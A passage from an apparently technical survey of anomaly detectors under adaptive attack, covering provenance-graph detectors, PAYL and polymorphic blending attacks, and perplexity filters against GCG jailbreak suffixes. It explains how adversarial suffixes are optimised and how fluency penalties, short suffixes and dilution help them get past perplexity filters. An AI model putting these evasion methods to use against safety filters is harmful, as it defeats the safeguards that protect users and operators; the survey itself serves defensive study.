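| Flash | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| NodLink | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Threatrace | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Magic | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Three of the detectors worked poorly on OpTC even before any evasion, so their apparent resistance to the attack there is weak evidence of robustness. Flash missed most malicious nodes, while Threatrace and Magic flagged 64% and 44% of the harmless ones. Attackers have trouble hiding from a detector that flags about half of all nodes, but few organisations could use one with so many false alarms.

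Attackers who did not know which detector they faced were less successful, but across six datasets they still reduced average recall by 20 percentage points for Flash and 53 for NodLink, with the other two detectors in between. Keeping the detector secret therefore weakens the attack considerably but does not stop it. Contorter has also been tested less thoroughly on live machines. About 81% of the copied actions ran successfully on a Windows test computer, but that test did not check whether a detector then missed the attack.

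Flash's developers had published an older robustness test, similar to the attack by Goyal and colleagues, that connects malicious nodes to randomly chosen harmless ones. When Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban ran this test on eight datasets, Flash's average recall rose from 0.72 to 0.85 because the random connections themselves looked odd. Contorter reduced average recall to 0.08 with about a sixth as many added edges. Passing the older test was therefore little evidence that Flash could detect an attacker who designs the evasion for it.

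The same problem affects the evidence for detectors that aim to resist mimicry. In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained their detector on altered copies of harmless graphs so that small changes would affect it less. The alterations follow rules about what can happen on a real computer; for instance, a file cannot connect to a network. They tested the detector with prepared manipulations that changed up to half of the nodes or edges. In the hardest test of added connections, MirGuard's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while those of three other detectors fell to between 0.49 and 0.66. This is a clear improvement, but none of the attacks used knowledge of MirGuard's design.

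*ProvAgent* (2026) learns how each identity on a system normally behaves, so harmless activity that is unusual for that identity raises suspicion. Its performance stayed stable under the code that Goyal and colleagues released, but that code targets other detectors, and Contorter shows how an attacker might choose activity that fits the identity. Heinzl and Nissl mention two more defences. One of them, R-CAID, ties each node's representation to the root cause of its activity, which addresses the short range that Goyal and colleagues exploited. It would be good to test each of these detectors against an attack designed for it before relying on it.

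### What the extra observation bought

Among the earlier monitors that Inoue and Somayaji compared, those that could distinguish more program states also tended to raise more false alarms. Some designers avoided this by deriving the normal profile from the program's code instead of from observed runs. Such a monitor should raise almost no false alarms, but it accepts anything the code allows, so it will miss attacks that misuse legitimate features. Most of the attacks in the original 1996 study were of this kind. In one, the attacker made sendmail save an undeliverable message under a file name that the attacker had already turned into a link.

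Host monitors that observe more have mostly made attacks harder without making systems immune. The strongest result for defenders is the attack on Apache that became impossible, but that result holds only if the training data is complete and the attacker keeps the same goal. Attacks have also tended to become easier once someone automated the work. Goyal and colleagues' program worked out a disguise with 300,000 edges in less than two seconds.

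## Byte-frequency network detection and polymorphic blending attacks

### How PAYL scores a packet

Unlike a host monitor, a network detector has to keep up with the traffic of a whole organisation, so designers have relied on features that are quick to compute. The simplest of these is how often each byte value occurs.

Data crosses a network in packets, which contain addressing information followed by content called the payload. Each byte of the payload has one of 256 values. In *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, Wang and Stolfo (2004) describe PAYL, a detector they built that learns how common each value is in normal traffic. In 185-byte payloads sent to one web server, they found only 83 of the 256 values, mostly letters, digits and punctuation; program code uses many of the others.

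PAYL keeps a separate profile for each combination of port and payload length. The port number indicates which service the packet is for, and byte frequencies vary by service. Encrypted logins use all byte values about equally often, whereas commands to a file-transfer server are mostly typed text. Length matters because long payloads are more likely to contain pictures or programs. Each profile contains the average share of every byte value and the standard deviation of that share. PAYL also merges the profiles of neighbouring lengths if they are similar, which saves memory and gives each profile more training data.

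The score of a new packet is its distance from the matching profile:

*d* = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| / (σᵢ + α), summed over the 256 byte values.

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of byte value *i* in the packet, and *m*ᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that share in training. The small constant α prevents division by zero when a value never occurred in training. If every share is one standard deviation from its average, the score is about 256, which Wang and Stolfo used as a threshold in some of their tests. With α at 0.001, a value that never occurred in training and makes up 1% of the packet adds 10 to the score, so a few dozen such values are enough to raise an alarm.

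Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on a simulated network with 97 attacks it could in principle detect. It caught 57 of them with the false-positive rate on each port below 1%. It did better on web and file-transfer traffic than on e-mail and remote logins, where people write more freely. It had trouble with, for example, a fake e-mail that sent the reader to a malicious website, since nothing in the text looked unusual. On real traffic to their department's web server, a profile from August flagged 1.3% of the packets in September, largely because applicants had started to upload PDF files.

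Another version of PAYL counts pairs of adjacent bytes, called 2-grams, instead of single bytes. It has 65,536 possible features and captures some of the bytes' order. Word-pair perplexity filters on language models use word order in a similar way.

### Why polymorphic attacks still stood out

A polymorphic attack changes its appearance every time the attacker sends it. Its attack vector exploits the flaw in the target, its attack body does the harm, and its decryptor restores the body after it arrives. The attacker encrypts the body with a new key each time and rewrites the decryptor with equivalent instructions, so a signature has little fixed text to match.

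PAYL can still detect such attacks because the encrypted code in every version contains many byte values that are rare in web requests. The attack tool CLET added bytes to bring the overall frequencies closer to normal, but it left the encrypted code unchanged. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) ran CLET's attacks against PAYL in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* and could set a threshold that caught every one.

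### The blending attack

Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls a computer that communicates with the target. The attacker knows that the target's network uses PAYL, but doesn't know its exact profile or threshold. The attack then has three steps:

1. The attacker collects some normal packets on their way to the target, or generates ordinary requests, and computes a profile from them with PAYL's own algorithm.
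2. The attacker replaces each byte value in the attack body with one that is common in normal traffic. The most frequent attack bytes get the most frequent normal bytes.
3. The attacker pads the packet with further bytes until its frequencies match the profile.

The packet includes a table of the substitutions, which the decryptor uses to recover the original code. The attacker cannot recode the attack vector, the decryptor or the table this way. Their bytes still count towards the score, so the attacker subtracts them from the target frequencies before choosing the substitutions.

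The padding serves the same purpose as the no-ops in Wagner and Soto's attacks. Recoding also disguises the harmful part, whereas a system-call attack that needs a call the program never normally makes cannot rename that call.

### An example with three symbols

Suppose normal traffic contains only the symbols a, b and c, at frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. The attack body has ten symbols, six of one kind and four of another. The attacker maps the more common one to a and the other to b.

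Padding can only add symbols, so the final packet must be long enough for six a's to make up no more than 50% of it and four b's no more than 30%. If *n*ᵢ is the number of times symbol *i* occurs in the recoded body and *f*ᵢ is its normal share, the length *L* must satisfy

*L* ≥ max(*n*ᵢ / *f*ᵢ) = max(6/0.5, 4/0.3) = max(12, 13.3).

The packet therefore needs at least 14 symbols. A packet of 14 cannot match the profile exactly, because 30% of 14 is not a whole number. The shortest exact match has 20 symbols:

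| Symbol | Normal share | In the recoded body | Padding | In the final packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| b | 30% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| c | 20% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The attacker rarely needs an exact match, though. Suppose each share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and α is zero. Without padding, the recoded body scores 8. Padding it to 14 symbols (seven a's, four b's and three c's) lowers the score to about 0.6, and padding it to 20 lowers it to zero. If the threshold is 3, or one standard deviation for each of the three symbols, the 14-symbol packet passes.

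The choice of substitution affects how much padding the attacker needs. If the attacker had mapped the more common symbol to b instead, the packet would have needed 6/0.3 = 20 symbols. Mapping one attack symbol to several normal ones can also reduce the padding. If two of the four b's become c's, the minimum packet length falls to 12 symbols.

Fogla and colleagues proved that their padding formula, which allows fractions of a byte, gives the shortest packet that matches the frequencies exactly. The proof is that the most overused symbol needs no padding, and in any shorter packet its share would be too high.

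### Results against PAYL

Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker some of the next day's traffic. They used a real exploit for a flaw in Windows Media Services, with a 558-byte attack body that contained 109 different byte values. The attacker's sample of normal traffic contained fewer than 90, so the attacker ran out of normal values and replaced the rarest attack bytes with values absent from the sample, which added some error.

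The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets, depending on their length, to build a stable profile of single bytes, and only 18 to 40 to build one of byte pairs.

Spreading the attack body over more packets left more room for padding in each one. Fogla and colleagues tried one substitution table for the whole attack and a separate one for each packet. The following table gives the number of packets needed to evade PAYL with whichever method needed fewer, first for single bytes and then for byte pairs.

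| PAYL's false-positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

A false-positive rate of 10% would have produced about 31,000 alarms a day on this traffic. Even at that setting, five packets of 730 bytes got past PAYL. Short packets were harder for the attacker to use because the substitution table took up much of the space. At 418 bytes and the same false-positive rate, only one of the two methods succeeded against each version of PAYL.

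The disguise also added very little to the attack's total size, because the exploit had to send about 10 kilobytes to cause the overflow anyway, and every attack in the table is smaller than that. An exploit that has to fit into one short packet would be much harder to blend.

The experiment measured anomaly scores and did not count compromised servers. This omission matters less than it did for Wagner and Soto's untested trace, because the decryptor restores the original code byte for byte. The experiment covers only one exploit and one department's web traffic, and web requests are unusually regular data.

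Counting byte pairs helped the defender only slightly. Both blended and normal packets scored higher on pairs than on single bytes, so the operator had to raise the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1% on 730-byte packets, the threshold was about 144 for single bytes and 626 for pairs. With the longest packets, the version that counted pairs was sometimes easier to evade.

### Hard in theory, quick in practice

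To evade a detector that records pairs of adjacent bytes, the attacker looks for a substitution that turns every pair in the attack body into one that occurs in normal traffic. Fogla and colleagues proved that finding such a substitution is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses diagrams in which byte values are points and a line joins any two values that occur next to each other. A one-to-one substitution works only if the attack's diagram fits inside the diagram of normal traffic, and deciding whether one fits inside another is a hard problem called subgraph isomorphism.

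But an attacker can avoid the hard problem. One way is to represent each bit of the attack body by a different normal pair and fill the gaps with other normal bytes. The resulting attack can consist entirely of familiar pairs, but it is very long. A simpler way is to match common pairs in the attack with common pairs in normal traffic and accept a few unfamiliar ones, since PAYL tolerates some deviation. Fogla and colleagues used this simpler method in their experiment.

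Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, extended the analysis to several other detectors. Like Wagner and Soto, they represented each detector as a finite automaton, but added probabilities to the transitions where the detector uses frequencies. They showed that finding a key for the attack body is NP-complete for two simple forms of encryption, byte substitution and XOR. The problem remains hard if the attacker accepts a fixed proportion of errors. Even deciding whether a blending attack exists is hard in general.

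Wagner and Soto could answer that question in under a second. Their attacker could choose each no-op separately, but a substitution has to stay the same throughout the attack body. A choice that helps in one place may therefore create an unfamiliar byte pair in another. This also makes things harder for the defender, because failing to find a good substitution usually doesn't prove that none exists, unlike a failed search by Wagner and Soto's method.

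Fogla and Lee then expressed the search as an integer programming problem, a standard form for which good software exists. Against the single-byte version of PAYL, the software took 6.5 seconds on average and came within 0.2% of the best possible solution. The results were almost the same as with the earlier paper's simple frequency matching. Against the version that counts byte pairs, they started from a random key and repeatedly made the change that improved it most, which took about ten minutes per problem. With PAYL set to a false-positive rate of 1%, two 730-byte packets evaded the single-byte version and three evaded the byte-pair version.

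XOR worked less well than substitution because a single key rarely turns all the attack bytes into normal ones. On the shorter packets, the distance from the single-byte profile was at least twice as large with XOR as with substitution. The encryption method therefore affected the attacker's chances more than the hardness proof did.

### Longer sequences

PAYL's own designers thought that a detector should look at longer sequences of bytes. Counting how often each one occurs is impractical, since there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of five bytes and a packet contains at most a thousand or so. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006), in *Anagram*, therefore built a detector that records only whether a sequence occurred in training. It stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact array of bits that is well suited to this kind of lookup. The score is

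number of unfamiliar sequences in the packet / total number of sequences in the packet.

Anagram is thus close to stide, with bytes in place of system calls. Ignoring frequencies made it more accurate. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch all their test attacks, the version with five-byte sequences flagged 0.006% of normal packets, compared with 0.089% for a version that used frequencies. But without frequencies, one attack in the training data can make its sequences permanently acceptable. To reduce this risk, Anagram uses known attack patterns to filter the training data.

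Wang and colleagues obtained the blending software from Fogla's group and adapted it to attack Anagram. They padded the packets with long web addresses from the target site, which consist of familiar sequences. Anagram still detected every version, because the decryptor, the encrypted code and the table took up at least 15% to 20% of each packet. In the worst case, detecting every version required accepting a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, or roughly ten false alerts an hour on one of the department's servers.

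This was a fairer test than running the old attack unchanged, but the adaptation changed the padding without recoding the attack body into familiar five-byte sequences. Wang and colleagues expected such recoding to be difficult but did not measure it. They are probably right, since recoding into familiar byte pairs is already hard.

Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch this, Anagram would have to flag packets with almost any unfamiliar sequence, which would raise its false-positive rate to between 10% and 25%. A detector that blocks packets outright could not operate at that rate, but they argued that it could be acceptable if flagged packets went to a second server, which would handle them normally but with heavy monitoring. If the second server takes 20% longer and receives 10% of the traffic,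 the average response time rises by only 2%.

### Several models at once

Fogla and colleagues suggested another way to capture longer structure, which is to count pairs of bytes separated by a fixed number ν of other bytes. This needs no more memory than counting adjacent pairs. The defender could choose ν at random and keep it secret, or use several values together so that an attack has to satisfy several models.

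Perdisci, Gu and Lee tested the second option in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (2006). They trained 11 one-class support vector machines, one for each gap from 0 to 10. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around normal examples without needing examples of attacks. The ensemble flagged a packet if most of the classifiers did.

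The test used four days of web requests and 18 attacks, only one of which was a blending attack. The following table gives the false-positive rate at which each detector caught all 18.

| Detector | False-positive rate needed |
|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 4.02% |
| PAYL, pairs | Missed the blending attack even at 11.25% |
| Ensemble of 11 classifiers | Below 0.5% |

The ensemble did much better than PAYL, although 0.5% is still about 1,600 flagged packets a day on that server. An ensemble of models using PAYL's distance score did no better than the best single model of that kind, probably because its members made the same mistakes, so adding models helps only if they differ enough.

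The blending attack in this test was designed to evade the version of PAYL that counts byte pairs and was not adapted to the ensemble, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the ensemble is to evade. In the same paper, a single model with PAYL's distance score, adjacent pairs and only ten groups of features did better than the ensemble, catching all 18 attacks at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Perdisci and colleagues still preferred the ensemble because they thought an attacker could easily adapt to a single model.

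Perdisci and colleagues therefore argued that the ensemble was robust but did not test it. In slides for the paper, they pointed out that a new attack would have to evade at least half the models at once. An attacker could do this by matching the frequencies of seven-byte sequences in normal traffic, which would satisfy the six models with gaps from 0 to 5. Six votes out of 11 are enough. The researchers thought existing substitution methods were unlikely to find a good match for sequences that long. This seems plausible. However, the NP-completeness result for pairs also seemed discouraging, and approximate methods were good enough in that case.

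### What secrecy buys the defender

Wang and Stolfo originally said that PAYL resisted mimicry because attackers would not know what traffic to the target looked like and would have to record it for a long time to find out. Fogla's attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets, which suggests otherwise, at least for an attacker who can observe traffic to the same server. It is less clear how well a profile from one site would work at another. *Anomalous Payload-based Worm Detection and Signature Generation* (Wang, Cretu and Stolfo, 2005) reported that site-specific profiles detected new worms accurately, and a worm might have to learn a new profile for each site it attacks. Even then, it is hard to hide what normal traffic looks like from someone who is allowed to send it.

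A randomly chosen secret is easier to protect. In Anagram, the defender can generate a random secret pattern that divides each packet into two interleaved parts, in chunks of at least ten bytes. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. An attacker who dilutes harmful code with padding can no longer be sure that each part contains enough padding. Splitting packets this way did not raise the false-positive rate much on average, but the rate varied considerably between patterns, especially for short sequences.

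Wang and colleagues measured those false alarms while catching their ordinary test attacks, not attacks designed to cope with random partitions. They also tried random partitions with PAYL and reported that these stopped the mimicry attack, but they gave no figures and said the overhead was substantial. The method should work mainly against dilution. If an attacker made every sequence in the packet familiar, the secret pattern would add little protection.

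Fogla (2007), in *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Intrusion Detection Systems*, described the attacker's choice more generally. If the defender picks one of *X* sufficiently different profiles at random, the attacker can try to match them all or guess which one is in use, with about a 1/*X* chance of being right. Guessing is a poor strategy against a single well-monitored target, because a wrong guess will probably raise an alarm, but it is more attractive against many targets. If a thousand sites each independently pick one of ten profiles at random, an attack that matches one profile should get past about a hundred sites.

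Fogla tested several random changes to PAYL with three exploits. Choosing half of the byte features at random, or monitoring a random section of each packet, gave only modest protection and sometimes made PAYL easier to evade, because it might ignore useful data. Randomly merging features worked better. This method used combinations that varied little in normal traffic, which made them more informative, and a blending attack had to be considerably larger to pass. For pairs, it also cut the time PAYL took to check 100,000 packets from 786 seconds to 172.

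Some of this improvement came from better features rather than secrecy, since removing noisy features without any randomness also made PAYL considerably harder to evade. Fogla reported results only for attacks designed for the original PAYL. He explained that attacks designed for the hardened versions matched the real profile less well, because the attacker's small sample gave a poor estimate of the new features. That is a reasonable defence of the test, but an attacker with more traffic might get a better estimate.

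The value of a secret also depends on whether the attacker can test guesses. An IDS that sends its alarms only to an administrator reveals little to someone outside the network. A filter that visibly refuses prompts shows the attacker the result of every attempt, so the attacker may soon work out a random choice that stays fixed.

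## The first perplexity filters, tested on machine-made gibberish

PAYL described normal traffic with a table of byte frequencies. A language model describes normal text much more closely because it predicts each token from all the tokens before it. By 2023, anyone could download such a model and use it to detect anomalous prompts. People had a reason to do this because a new kind of jailbreak ended in gibberish.

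### Where the gibberish comes from

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for adversarial suffixes. Such a search needs a number to improve, and it is hard to express the harmfulness of an answer as a number. GCG instead uses the probability that the model will begin its reply by agreeing. If *r* is the harmful request, *s* the suffix and *y* an opening such as "Sure, here is", the search tries to minimise

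*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *r*, *s*).

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had used a similar shortcut a month earlier in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They found that a model that begins with harmful text usually continues with it.

GCG starts from a meaningless placeholder, typically 20 tokens long. At each step it uses the model's gradients to shortlist tokens that might lower *L*, tries some of them as replacements, and keeps the best one. A typical run takes 500 steps.

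*L* has no term for readability, and unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens. If each token of ordinary text is about as hard to guess as one of 20 equally likely options, only about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of those suffixes resemble ordinary text. A search that ignores fluency will therefore almost always end on improbable text. Even so, Zou and colleagues noticed fragments in the results that looked like instructions about how to begin the reply.

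A single suffix, optimised on 25 requests, made the open model Vicuna-7B comply with 98 of 100 new requests and Llama-2-7B-Chat, also open, with 84. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on some commercial ones. When the researchers tried several suffixes per request, at least one succeeded for 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% to GPT-4, but only 2% to Claude 2.

### Perplexity and dilution

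For a prompt *x* of *t* tokens, perplexity is

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ), summed over all *t* tokens.

A token's surprisal is −log *p*, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and one at 1 in 3,000 has about 8. Perplexity converts the average surprisal back into a number of equally likely options.

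Perplexity depends on an average, so ordinary text dilutes a strange suffix. The table below assumes a 40-token request at 3 nats per token and a suffix at 8 nats per token.

| Text | Total surprisal | Tokens | Perplexity | Perplexity of the last ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 120 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Request and 20-token suffix | 280 | 60 | 106 | 2,980 |
| Request and 5-token suffix | 160 | 45 | 35 | 245 |
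| 20-token suffix alone | 160 | 20 | 2,980 | 2,980 |

A filter with a threshold of 100 would catch the long, 20-token suffix and miss the short one. It would also miss the long suffix if the attacker's request had 200 ordinary tokens before it, because the perplexity of the whole prompt would be only about 32. The padding in a polymorphic blending attack lowers PAYL's score in much the same way.

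Windowed perplexity limits this dilution. The filter computes the perplexity of each stretch of *w* tokens and uses the highest value:

The windowed perplexity of a text *x* is PPL_*w*(*x*) = max over windows *j* of exp( −(1/*w*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ), where the sum runs over the *w* tokens in window *j*.

Text outside a window no longer affects its average, so a longer request doesn't help the attacker. If the suffix is shorter than the window, a few ordinary tokens beside it can still lower the average, which is why the five-token suffix scores 245 in the last column instead of 2,980. A shorter window would prevent this, but a typing error or an unusual name would then be more likely to trigger an alarm.

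Hu et al. (2025), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, label individual tokens as suspicious. Their method takes neighbouring tokens into account because the tokens of an adversarial suffix occur together. It can highlight the suspicious part of a prompt, which makes an alarm easier to understand than a single score does.

### When the search also has to be fluent

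Jain and colleagues tested both filters on five open models with six or seven billion parameters each. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests, so only an added suffix could trigger the filters. The plain filter let through at most 1% of the GCG prompts on any model, and the windowed filter, with ten-token windows, let through none.

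These were GCG's usual suffixes, and the search had made no attempt to evade a filter. Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and added a penalty for perplexity to the search:

new loss = (1 − α) × *L*(*s*) + α × perplexity penalty.

A larger α puts more weight on fluency. At α = 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Jain and colleagues judged that the attack at that weight was about as effective as sending the request with no suffix. At higher weights it did even worse.

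Shorter suffixes gave the attacker better results. With α still at 0.1 and windows of ten tokens, the averages were as follows:

| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Share that passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

Without any suffix, Vicuna complied with 5% of the requests and Guanaco, another of the models, with 31%. A success rate of 52% suggests that the ten-token attack was still quite effective, so the conclusion that the filter succeeds even against an informed attacker seems too strong for short suffixes.

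Jain and colleagues did not report how often the same prompt both passed the filter and succeeded as an attack. For ten-token suffixes, the share that did both could have been anywhere from zero to 32%. It would have been about 17% if passing the filter and succeeding as an attack were unrelated. The true figure was probably lower, since it was hard for the search to achieve both goals at once. Jain and colleagues also counted any reply that contained no stock refusal phrase from a list as a success, so some of the successes may have been useless answers.

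The filters wrongly flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6% of prompts and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco. These errors may be partly because the thresholds came from AdvBench, whose requests are more uniform than ordinary instructions.

Jain and colleagues thought that refusing one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable. They suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence instead, much as Anagram's designers proposed a second server for suspicious packets. One option was to have another language model paraphrase the prompt, which usually removes the suffix. On Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as without a suffix, but it made answers to ordinary instructions about 10% worse. Paraphrasing only flagged prompts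 would limit this loss of quality.

### Length as a second feature

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used a much larger collection of harmless text, which gives a better idea of where false alarms come from. The collection had about 175,000 prompts, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Alon and Kamfonas also generated 1,407 prompts by running GCG on Vicuna, and later set aside those that still had the placeholder suffix. They scored everything with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a filter of this kind needs no access to the model it protects.

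About 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200. Real suffixes thus stood out more than the one in the example above. If a request has 15 tokens at 3 nats each, a 20-token suffix has to average nearly 10 nats per token to bring the whole prompt to a perplexity of 1,000.

Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. One-word replies such as "yes" and "thanks" had no score because GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from. Such replies make sense in a conversation, so a filter that scored them along with the preceding messages would probably do better.

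GCG prompts are never that short, since they consist of a full request and a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier, built from decision trees, on perplexity and length together. They judged it by

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. F₂ gives recall more weight, which suits an operator who considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

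| Detector | F₂, all attacks | F₂, GCG prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set. Its F₂ scores imply that it flagged hardly any of the roughly 26,000 harmless ones, far fewer than the one in ten that Jain and colleagues reported. But the classifier learned from labelled GCG prompts that came from the same search, with the same settings, as the test prompts, so it is partly a detector of known attacks. Alon and Kamfonas did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. They expected that a search like the one Jain and colleagues had tried would produce lower perplexities.

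The test set also contained 23 human-written jailbreaks. The classifier caught none of them, because they had about the same perplexity and length as harmless prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) later found the same weakness with other fluent jailbreaks.

NVIDIA still offers a perplexity filter in NeMo Guardrails, its software for controlling language models' inputs and outputs. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the filter scores the beginning and end of each prompt separately with a larger version of GPT-2. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flagged 0.04% of prompts that were not jailbreaks. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, so that result doesn't show how well the filter would catch new ones. The low false-positive rate is more informative, but it depends on two restrictions. The filter skips prompts of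 20 words or fewer, which avoids the problem with short replies, and NVIDIA intends it only for English, since code and other languages cause many more false alarms.

### Whether attacks would stay weak

Experience with image classifiers had made researchers pessimistic about detectors. Zou and colleagues observed that detectors of adversarial images had "universally failed", because attackers could fool the detector and the classifier together as easily as the classifier alone. Jain and colleagues thought text might be different.

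Jain and colleagues argue from the fact that text is discrete. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, so the gradient reliably shows which changes will help the attack, and an image has enough pixels to satisfy several goals at once. A token can only be replaced by another token, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a large change poorly, so the attacker has to run the model on many candidates. The paper allowed 513,000 model evaluations for an attack on text, whereas a single gradient can be enough to attack an image.

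A longer suffix doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Being allowed to change an image more can only help an attacker, but each token added to a suffix multiplies the number of possible suffixes, while the computation available to search them stays the same. If the suffix also has to be fluent, the search may reach that limit before it finds one that works. On this view, even a simple filter could be useful because it makes an attack that already needs a lot of computation need more, especially if the defender keeps the filter's details secret.

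Generating the prompts was slow but feasible. Alon and Kamfonas took 50 hours on one graphics processor to generate their GCG prompts for 67 harmful requests, or about 45 minutes per request. An attacker can also reduce the time per request by using one universal suffix for many requests. A fluent suffix would take longer to find, but it could be reused in the same way.

It was also unclear whether fluent suffixes that worked were rare or just hard to find. Unlike Wagner and Soto's exhaustive search, GCG tries only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

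Carlini and colleagues had already shown how misleading such failures could be. They took snippets of text from Wikipedia, tried up to a million short additions to each on GPT-2, and chose as the target a next token that very few of the additions produced, so that a solution was guaranteed to exist. They gave this task to two leading text optimisers of the time. The better one, ARCA, found a solution in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. ARCA had made Vicuna produce toxic words at most 8% of the time. Within about a month, GCG got Vicuna to comply with 99% of harmful requests. The tasks were somewhat different, but this was still a large change in what an automated attack could do.

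Attacks on models that accept images as well as text gave further reason for caution. Carlini and colleagues altered images to make several of these models, including one built on Vicuna, produce toxic text every time. These systems therefore had the weakness, but it was harder to reach through text. Schwinn et al., in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, pointed out that someone who can download a model can also avoid discrete text by attacking the numbers that represent each token inside it. A prompt filter doesn't stop this attack, but the filter's owner is usually trying to protect a model that outsiders can reach only through text.

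In Jain and colleagues' own tests, GCG failed under the perplexity penalty, but it did find a prompt that made a paraphrasing model reproduce a ten-token suffix exactly. An optimiser from 2023 could thus defeat one defence it had not been designed for. The perplexity filter was harder to defeat because the whole suffix had to be fluent and still change the model's answer.

The premise that text is hard to optimise held up for some time. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described the search for adversarial text as extremely inefficient and close to random. But they did not conclude that language models were safe, because people were writing better attacks by hand than the optimisers could find. A filter would have to stop both kinds of attack, and Alon and Kamfonas had already reported 23 handwritten jailbreaks that theirs missed.

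The optimistic argument also depended on the optimisers available at the time, and Jain and colleagues acknowledged that better ones could put language models back in the same position as image classifiers. Optimisers have since improved a great deal. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents designed search methods that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones.

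## Perplexity limits tested against attackers who adapt to them

Jain and colleagues (2023) left open whether better attacks would get past a perplexity filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, using attacks adapted to their filter. That filter is the closest language-model counterpart to the version of PAYL that counts byte pairs.

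### A filter built from word pairs

The filter uses counts of bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens, from about a trillion tokens of books, scientific papers, computer code, forum posts and web pages. If *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of times token *b* followed token *a*, and *C*(*a*) is the number of times *a* occurred, then the estimated probability of *b* after *a* is

*P*(*b* | *a*) = *C*(*a*, *b*) / *C*(*a*).

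Boreiko and colleagues added one to the count of every pair, so a pair that never occurred has a tiny probability instead of zero.

The filter moves a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, with probabilities *P*₁ to *P*₇, and its perplexity is

PPL = (1/*P*₁ × 1/*P*₂ × … × 1/*P*₇)^(1/7).

A prompt passes only if every window scores below 38,276. At this threshold, 99.9% of windows from real text and 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of harmless instructions pass.

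Suppose each ordinary pair in a window has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a strange pair has a probability of 1 in a billion. A window with one strange pair has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes, while two strange pairs raise the perplexity to about 52,000 and the window fails. The filter therefore lets through an occasional typing error or unusual name, and an attacker can exploit this leeway.

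Longer sequences made the filter worse. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs but 33 trillion triples, far more than the corpus could contain. Ordinary text therefore includes many triples that never appear in the corpus, and the threshold has to rise to let that text through. Anagram could use sequences of five bytes partly because a byte has only 256 possible values.

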